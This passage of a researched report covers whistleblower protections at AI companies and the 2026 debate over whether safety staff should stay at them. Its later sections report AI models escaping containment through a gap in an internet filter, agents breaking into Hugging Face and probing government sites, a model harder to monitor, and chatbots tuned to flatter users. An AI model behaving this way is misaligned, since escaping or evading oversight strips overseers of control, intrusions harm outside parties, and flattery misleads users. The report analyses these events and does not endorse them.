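| EU AI Act | Breaches of the Act | EU AI Office, national authorities, sometimes the public | Protection since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers and security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Bill only |

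SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, is the first American law to deal directly with employees' warnings about the most powerful AI models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

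The ban on misleading statements makes the Act much more useful to whistleblowers. California already protected any employee who reported a breach of law to the government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee of a covered company may now report a misleading safety statement, because such a statement can be a breach. The complaint does not need to mention investors.

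A smaller group, called "covered employees", may also report danger where nobody has broken a law. These are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the group probably includes most people whose work concerns AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

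The threshold for catastrophic risk is high, according to the definition reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. There must be a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human would not count, however large. Few people could say with confidence whether a new kind of risk would kill 40 people or 60, so the 50-person threshold may discourage staff from reporting.

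Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. Executives accused of wrongdoing do not receive reports about themselves. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way even without the report. These provisions would have addressed some of Haugen's complaints about having to rely on her managers.

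The penalties for retaliation are weak. The state can fine a company $10,000, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. An employee's own lawsuit is a better deterrent. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also records that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower section. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the Act may not protect the people who discover a problem. It is also unclear what the attorney general could do about a catastrophic risk if the company had broken no law.

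An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included protections for employees, which Whistleblower Network News described in *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out. The governor signed the last amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

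The omission matters less because New York's general labour law is broader than California's. The text published by the New York State Senate protects an employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. An employee who goes to a public body must usually have tried to alert the employer first, with exceptions that include imminent danger. The RAISE Act also bans misleading safety statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). From January, employees can report a breach of that ban under the labour law. The Act also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state.

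Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for a report. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. People outside the EU can use this channel, but the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so someone in San Francisco could hardly rely on it to keep a job in California.

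### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Employees could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

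The bill would cover contractors and former staff. It would offer reinstatement and double back pay, as well as a jury trial if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days to decide a case. No contract, including the kind of agreement OpenAI used, could waive these rights. The bill would not protect disclosures to the press.

One objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is vague, and that companies could face claims from any employee who disagreed with a decision to release a model. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have applied the phrase to government employees for decades. That experience should help, although judges have had little practice deciding what makes a danger from an AI model specific.

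Twenty-two groups endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The committee had not acted by June 2026, and only one of its 23 members was a cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment is not known to have become law.

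Congress could also weaken state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, employees could lose protection in practice even if California's general whistleblower law survived. If Congress cancelled the state's ban on misleading safety statements, such statements would no longer be a breach of state law for employees to report.

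### Where employees can get help

Haugen did not know how to compare lawyers, and employees of AI companies now have more laws to choose between than she did. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded in Berlin, researches whistleblower protection at AI companies and supports individuals. On its page about Haugen's case, AIWI offers confidential, anonymous conversations and access to pro bono lawyers. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reports.

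Organisations besides Whistleblower Aid, which represented Haugen, also support whistleblowers. The National Whistleblower Center campaigns for the federal bill. Psst, a non-profit, lets people in technology companies deposit information in an encrypted store, where its lawyers can look for others with the same concern. This could help someone who has seen only part of a problem and does not want to act alone. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, helped the signatories of the 2024 letter for free.

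An adviser has to consider early on whether the employee should raise the problem internally. AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first, and says the National Whistleblower Center urges great caution about company channels. The figure is less alarming than it looks because most whistleblowers tell their employer first, so they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reports were no riskier than others. It does show why the order of steps matters, especially at a private company.

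### An example: a safety report that understates a danger

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. In her tests, the model helps people with little training complete steps they usually fail. In its published safety report, the company says the model offers little beyond what is already online, and it omits her worst results. Her managers tell her the tests were unrealistic, and they may believe it.

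An AI company employee whose tests reveal a danger can begin with the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. Testing for that danger is her job, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. She can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but to win a retaliation case she would have to show reasonable cause for that belief. Her test results should be enough. If she worked in marketing and had only heard about the results, she could still report a misleading statement, though she might not have access to the anonymous channel.

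If the company does nothing, or if she does not trust it, she can report both the danger and the misleading statement directly to California's attorney general. The company could answer that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, a defence the Act allows. That might save it from a penalty, but she would still be protected if her belief was reasonable, even if it was wrong.

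California's list of catastrophic risks includes expert help with a biological weapon. If she had instead found that the model was very good at manipulating lonely people, she probably could not use either ground, because the ban on misleading statements about risk uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. She might still have a case if the company had broken its own published safety plan.

She would have to argue to the SEC that the omission misled investors about something important to them. At Anthropic, she could point to the company's public filings, and Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her if she had already told her manager that shareholders were being deceived. At OpenAI, she would need to find out what the company had told its private investors, and she should file with the SEC before relying on Dodd-Frank. At either company, a complaint that mentioned only biological weapons would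 leave her in the same position as Baig.

An employee in the company's New York office could report a danger to a public body without having to show that it might kill a minimum number of people, though she would usually have to tell a supervisor first. In the Paris office, she could tell the AI Office that the company had failed to assess the model's risks properly, and the EU's whistleblower directive would protect her. The federal bill would let her take the same information to a member of Congress from any American office. SB 53 lets her approach a "federal authority", but LawAI warns that this may not include members of Congress.

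She would take a much greater risk by sending the results to a newspaper, as Haugen did. None of the American laws in the table clearly protects doing that or giving confidential results to an outside safety group. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 in a dispute over contacts of this kind, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

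## 2026: the dispute over whether safety staff should stay at AI companies

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on 1 October 2026, near the end of a series of departures from AI companies that had begun in February. Several people who left said publicly that their employers were taking reckless risks. Other employees thought the danger was just as serious but kept their jobs. A week after the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the deep learning methods behind today's models, published a letter urging staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

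### Departures from February to October

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in February when researchers responsible for safeguards quit both OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly warned of the risks. Of the two best-known departures, only Mrinank Sharma's had much to do with catastrophic risk. Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

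Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2026, which he considered more cautious. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

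David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

### OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals the day they happened. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it. The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. On 9 October the company replied that it had acted over a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety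 concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. Tomek Korbak dealt with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company objected to how he did it but gave him no details. Mikita Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI models' reasoning understandable to the people who monitor it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

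In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) adds that OpenAI told Balesni he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Jasmine Wang says an IT error gave her access to an executive's email, and that she opened it by accident and reported this within minutes. As the founder of AIWI, Koch was likely to side with the researchers, but his article sets out their version in detail.

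Constantin also reports an allegation that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Those claims don't necessarily conflict. Staff can break a rule about handling information without leaking any, and a company that guards valuable and dangerous technology has good reason to enforce such rules. Disappearing messages might suggest concealment, though many people use them for ordinary privacy. Such messages also leave less evidence for either side. OpenAI could settle more of the dispute than the researchers can, since it investigated and has not published its findings.

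The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. The three researchers warned that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals could discourage open disagreement. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports this fear. Employees who deal with outside evaluators now have to guess which conversations the company will regard as part of their job.

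The 20 House Democrats who wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October asked for a promise to protect whistleblowers. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

### Bengio's letter

Bengio (2026) begins *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* by admitting that he long played down colleagues' warnings that the field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. He could no longer do this after ChatGPT came out, when he saw how far the field had advanced towards capable systems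 that nobody knew how to control.

He says he is not judging people who stay, and he grants that they have real reasons to. He asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to belong to an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. The argument behind the request has roughly five steps:

1. The leading companies are building systems they cannot reliably control, and no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.
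2. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.
3. The chief executives will not stop by themselves. They have often spoken about the danger, but shareholders, profit and competition push them on.
4. Governments are not on course to regulate in time.
5. People who care about safety can therefore do more good outside the race.

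The fourth step had recent support. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is less decisive than it looks. Safety work may prevent some accidents even if it doesn't slow the race enough. Bengio needs the stronger claim that the same people would reduce the risk more by leaving, and for that he relies mainly on the fifth step. His example is LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he says it has a plan to secure billions more.

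LawZero has the advantage of not answering to shareholders. But Bengio is recruiting for an organisation he runs, and its success would depend on companies and governments adopting its methods. A researcher who moves there also gives up any chance to examine the big companies' models before release.

His account of motivated reasoning is harder to dismiss. A well-paid researcher with company shares and fascinating work has strong incentives to believe that staying is also the responsible choice. That is a reason to be more skeptical of the arguments for staying, but it doesn't show that they are false. People who leave can also have self-serving reasons, such as relief at no longer being responsible. An employee could guard against both biases by writing down in advance which company decisions would make them resign.

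### What the people who resigned add

Like many worried staff, Coxon had already tried the compromise of moving to the company that seemed more careful. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon concluded there that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible AI company and was therefore racing to reach self-improving superintelligence first.

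Bengio rejects this reasoning when companies use it, because each can say that it would deploy the technology more ethically than its rivals, and if they all believe this, they will all race. An employee who stays because a less careful person would take the job is reasoning in a similar way. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that races makes its rivals hurry, while someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour does not obviously make anyone go faster.

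In a passage from *TIME* that Bengio quotes, Coxon also described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who stayed, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part as safely as possible. If he is right, many people stay without a clear plan for changing the company, and the good they do depends on their particular jobs.

Robinson criticized the way OpenAI works. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought could not continue as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he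 said OpenAI was still failing to take enough care as it sprinted from one launch to the next.

This is a serious challenge to the idea that good people make a company safe, and it comes from someone who had worked on the safety of a dozen launches. But it does not follow that good people should leave. Somebody would have to build the layers of backup, and Robinson's remark that "other people" know how to do it seems to support hiring nuclear engineers more than it supports safety staff leaving. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

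The two men also had very different jobs. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his resignation took a skilled worker away from the activity he thought dangerous. Robinson worked on making that activity less dangerous, and his departure left fewer people doing so. Bengio addressed his letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. They include people in both kinds of job, but the case for leaving is much stronger for those who make models more capable.

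### Access and influence

Bengio himself gives one of the best reasons to stay: people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Much of what needs checking is never released. Heath (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the escape that preceded OpenAI's first training pause involved an unreleased model. Outsiders cannot test such a model without an invitation, and METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI asked it to.

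Safety staff can also act before a model is finished. They may help choose which behaviour the training rewards and which tests a model has to pass, and they write reports that accompany a launch. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. An outside critic would probably have learned of the problem only once customers were using the model. Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that scrapping it looked like a good decision but that OpenAI should not be the one to make it. Both points are reasonable, but while the decision belongs to OpenAI, it matters who designs and runs the tests.

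Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, made a more modest case in his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a company in a hurry, whose leaders would accept little delay or expense for safety, with about ten employees who took the danger seriously. Those ten could still look for evidence that a model was working against its developers, and they could introduce precautions that took so little time and money that nobody would object. Researchers outside the company could help by developing these precautions in advance.

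Shlegeris's argument already assumes that the company is racing, so evidence of racing does not refute it. The argument is weakest on how much ten people can do. If the necessary precautions are expensive, or if the only safe course is to stop, the ten will not get their way. They also need to talk to researchers outside the company, but the reported grounds for OpenAI's dismissals included chats with someone at Shlegeris's own organisation.

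80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has advised that jobs at leading AI companies may be the most useful option for some people and seriously harmful for others, depending on the role. This advice fits the difference between Coxon's job and Robinson's.

### Staying while believing the risk is high

Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and kept his job. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. AFP reports that he put the chance at more than 10 per cent over the next decade. He judged the risk from current models low. He said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to ensure that AI surpassing human abilities would obey its creators.

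Hubinger's position can be consistent, even though many people would regard a one-in-ten chance of extinction as a reason to resign the same day. If other companies would build the technology without Anthropic, most of the danger remains whether he works there or not, and a safety researcher could help find the missing plan. His position depends on Anthropic's participation not speeding up the race much and on its research on the problem having a fair chance of success. Outsiders cannot easily check either condition, and Coxon evidently doubted the first.

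By staying, Hubinger also showed that someone could endorse a severe criticism of Anthropic and remain in a senior post. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that several of Coxon's colleagues did the same. Such statements may persuade the public more than a resignation letter, because the company cannot attribute them to a bitter former employee. They also help everyone else who warns about AI, since it is hard to call a fear absurd when people building the technology share it. Critics can reply that employing people who are so frank about the danger gives a company credibility, which may help it attract staff and customers.

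### Who takes the empty post

Perhaps the most common reason for staying is the fear that a less careful person will fill the job. The strength of this reason depends on how much less careful the replacement would be. If a researcher catches ten serious faults a year and her successor would catch eight, her staying means that two more faults are caught each year. If the company would leave the post empty, her staying means that ten more are caught.

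The same calculation applies to pretraining work like Coxon's. If Anthropic could quickly hire someone equally good, his resignation barely slowed the company, and its main effect came from what he said in public. So anyone who argues that safety researchers are hard to replace but pretraining researchers are easy to replace needs evidence about the labour market.

Bengio hopes that many researchers will leave together. A company may be able to replace one careful researcher with another, but it would soon run out of candidates if most of them went to non-profits. It would then have to slow down, hire people who worried less, or do without the work. Whether the public became safer would depend on which it chose. Bengio's argument is strongest if the company slows down, but he gives little reason to expect that, since he describes executives who feel unable to leave the race.

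Curi gives some reason to think the best staff are hard to replace. Competition for the most sought-after researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they wanted to keep such people. But only a small elite has this bargaining power, and many of them build models rather than check them. A company may not be desperate to keep a safety researcher whose work delays a launch, even if such researchers are scarce.

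### Organising together

Employees who are hard to replace can also threaten to leave together, which combines Hirschman's exit and voice. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might quit unless he was reinstated. He was back within days. The employees were defending a popular chief executive and the value of their shares, so the episode shows how much power they had but not that they would use it for safety.

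The largest joint effort of 2026 was the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 1,300 by September. The signatories warned that once AI could automate AI research, its abilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Because each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" such research across all companies.

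The statement asked for a way to slow every company at once, which neither a resignation nor a quiet argument with a manager can achieve. It was also rather cautious. It demanded nothing of the signatories' employers, and nobody promised to stop work if governments failed to act. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so it was hardly a revolt against management. Their signatures probably made it safer for junior colleagues to join.

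John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment beside his signature, saying that the companies should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily even before the government became involved.

Curi describes more direct pressure inside OpenAI. Greg Brockman, its president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent auditing. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

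This influence frustrated some officials. One person close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader in policy, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is decent evidence that staff had some effect, because the person making it disliked the result. It also raises the fair objection that nobody elected these researchers, and that a group that can block a political donation could in principle block a safety agreement it disliked.

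Staff who organise can still be fired. Koch points out that OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after Brockman signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. No strike or mass resignation is known to have followed, and the threat of a collective exit may be strongest while it remains untested.

### Who caused OpenAI's training pauses

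OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are the strongest candidates for successful reform from inside, because a company that stops training its best models loses time to its competitors. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to need further pauses later.

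In its September report on Coxon, Fortune wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to the July statement. OpenAI's own explanations suggest other reasons. The August measures followed the Hugging Face break-in and tests indicating that Astra, a model then in preparation, might have "critical" hacking abilities. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the company said it aimed to ensure the technology's safety. OpenAI's incident report linked the second pause to an escape on 20 September, in which a research model found a gap in the filter limiting its internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*.

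The incidents explain the decision better than staff pressure does. The timing fits them well, and the July signatories had asked for a way to slow all companies together, not for one company to stop. The company's silence about its staff is not conclusive, since it may prefer not to admit that they forced the decision. Staff pressure may have made the decision easier, and employees certainly contributed through their ordinary work, which included running the tests that showed what Astra could do.

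There is a slightly better case that staff influenced what Altman said. At a company meeting in September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) connects this with resignations and public warnings by former researchers, but also with new disclosures about agents breaking out of their test environments.

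The other decisions that people offer as internal successes have similarly mixed causes.

| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | Evidence that staff influenced it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | Fortune links them partly to the July statement | Escapes, break-ins and worrying test results |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed the company's own tests | Public alarm after a summer of incidents |
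| No further $25 million donation | Researchers had openly criticised the group | Political backlash against AI |
| Support for state bills | Employees say they pushed for it | Executives expected regulation and wanted to shape it |

OpenAI told Curi that it had a lot of internal debate, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy positions. The cancelled release is the clearest success for people who stayed, because it followed from a test the company itself had set. OpenAI could also reverse the decision, and by November it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

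A failed internal warning at OpenAI is easier to trace than any of these successes. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*. After the break-in, OpenAI built new monitors. In late October it said that these had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident, Constantin reports. A replay is easier than real monitoring because the designers already know what kind of attack to look for. Even so, the result suggests that better monitoring of the kind the two employees wanted could have given OpenAI more than a day to intervene.

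## How far Facebook's experience applies to AI companies

In October 2026, the week a film about her disclosures opened, Haugen said that helping whistleblowers was the best hope of reining in AI (KUAR, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope*, 2026). She explained why in another interview, GZERO Media's *Whistleblowers & how to activate a new era of digital accountability*. Technology changes quickly and governments move slowly, she said, so the gap between them will keep widening, and the best way to narrow it is to encourage people to speak out.

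Haugen's approach needs conscientious people to keep taking jobs at AI companies, because employees can disclose only what they have seen. In Cambridge, she said such people should keep taking jobs at Facebook. But she puts the public ahead of the employer, and told Cadwalladr that people are human beings first, citizens second and employees third.

### Who makes the comparison

Few people cite Haugen's case when they argue about whether AI safety staff should stay in their jobs. Bengio, Coxon and Shlegeris based their arguments mainly on conditions at the AI companies. Those who do mention her are mostly journalists and supporters of whistleblowers, most of whom want to make disclosure easier or less necessary.

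AIWI, the group Karl Koch founded, offers Haugen's story to AI company staff as evidence that speaking up works. She is one of six named people in its *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*, and AIWI says in its announcement that her testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. That overstates her influence on the European law, whose main provisions were already in the 2020 proposal. AIWI is more careful in its longer study of her case, where it says it is unclear how far the changes Facebook announced in the weeks after her disclosures addressed her central allegations.

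Transformer lists Haugen among the whistleblowers behind some of the biggest stories in technology. Its lesson for executives is that a trustworthy internal channel could let AI companies fix problems before staff take documents elsewhere. The journalist who wrote the article had worked on the Snowden documents, and he found that nearly all his sources had tried an official channel before they approached the press or legislators.

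Billy Perrigo, who was reporting on Facebook in 2021, expected a whistleblower like Haugen to emerge from an AI company. In *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, he wrote that he felt as he had in the summer before she came forward, when outsiders could see the problem but lacked hard evidence from inside. In late 2021, Michael Atkinson, a former inspector general of the US intelligence community, called Haugen perhaps the world's most prominent AI whistleblower (*AI Weapons Need Human Safeguards*). He had a point, since Facebook's ranking software used machine learning, but the systems that worry people in 2026 can do far more than rank posts.

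Casey Newton's June 2024 Platformer article, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, comes closest to arguing that reform from inside fails. He described a cycle he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealists to build safeguards and backs them for a while, then executives lose interest and cut the team's funding. Some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Newton thought this cycle had led Haugen to speak out and was now under way at OpenAI. The announcement in the last step closely matches what Facebook said when it split up Civic Integrity.

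Gawker's *All Facebook Employees Should Just Quit*, published days after Haugen's television interview, made a blunter version of the argument. It quoted her remark about colleagues who had ground themselves down, and it concluded that only an idiot could still believe in change from the inside. The article was about Facebook, but people now draw the same conclusion about AI companies. That conclusion overlooks the corrections that staff did win at Facebook, several of which are known only because Haugen's documents record them.

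Zoë Hitzig, a former safety worker who left OpenAI over advertising, compared the company with early Facebook in an essay that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Facebook had promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving people more control gave them less. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published principles but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company a strong reason to override its own rules. She wanted a board with independent experts and users' representatives to have binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising.

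Antonina Vykhrest, who had worked on safety at TikTok, thought the platforms' experience made safety staff more valuable to AI companies. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argued that adding safeguards after launch costs much more and works less well than designing them in, so companies should put specialists on product teams from the start. Vykhrest and Hitzig can both be right, because Hitzig was writing about what a company will do once its revenue is at stake, and Vykhrest about what its staff know how to do.

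### Who can stop a launch

Facebook's integrity staff needed other departments' consent to change the ranking, and Zuckerberg settled the disputes. Safety staff at AI companies have a tool that Facebook's integrity staff mostly lacked, a test that a model must pass before release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed such a test. Employees in California can also hold executives to the safety plan that state law requires the largest developers to publish.

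Executives still decide how much testing to do and how to interpret the results. In April 2025, insiders told reporters that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released, according to AIWI, which did not ask the companies in its collection to respond. More recently, according to Koch et al., OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that nobody could monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes in its technical paper as harder to monitor.

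Objecting may also be risky. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. AI safety staff have somewhat more formal power than Facebook's integrity staff had, but they still only advise on the decisions that matter most.

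### Whether safety helps sales

At Facebook, a safer feed often meant shorter visits and fewer advertisements sold. Safety and revenue conflict less directly at a company that sells AI agents to businesses. A customer who pays for an agent to write software does not want one that breaks into other companies' systems or hides its mistakes, so work that prevents this also improves the product. The customer has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Precautions against that earn little and take time, so rivals may launch first.

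Consumer chatbots are much closer to Facebook. Hitzig cites reports that OpenAI already tries to increase daily users, and she thinks it probably does so by making the model more flattering. Advertising strengthens that incentive because people can see more ads the longer they talk to the chatbot. Pascual reports that Haugen expects the next major legal battle to be over the AI friends that minors talk to.

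In August 2025 the press reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. According to AIWI, Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it. Most of the failures in Haugen's documents were different, because specialists had usually warned executives, who then overruled them. In the chatbot case the people responsible for objecting had agreed, so more staff of the same kind might not have helped.

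### Measuring harm and forecasting it

Facebook could test almost any change before adopting it. Progressive Hub's *Understand integrity work in social media companies to make them change* describes how the company makes the change for some users, withholds it from a randomly chosen comparison group, and compares the two groups' metrics. These tests let data scientists tell that people were as active as before after Facebook stopped giving angry reactions any weight.

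Nobody can measure a catastrophe with such a trial. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control, has to forecast the harm from laboratory tests, and managers can reply that the tests are unrealistic. AI safety staff may therefore find it harder to win arguments with data than Facebook's staff did.

The difference is smaller than it appears, because Facebook's staff often had the data and still lost the argument, as they did over downstream MSI. Facebook's trials also measured the gravest harms Haugen described, such as ethnic violence, poorly. AI companies have begun to see some of the harms their staff predicted. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into real systems, and a warning about poor monitoring is much easier to believe after such an incident.

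### What an AI company's documents could show

Haugen's documents were powerful because they showed a gap between what Facebook knew and what it told the public. The first AI whistleblowers had nothing comparable. Newton noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the 2024 open letter, made only one specific complaint in *The New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo was still bound by confidentiality agreements, which may explain why he gave so little detail.

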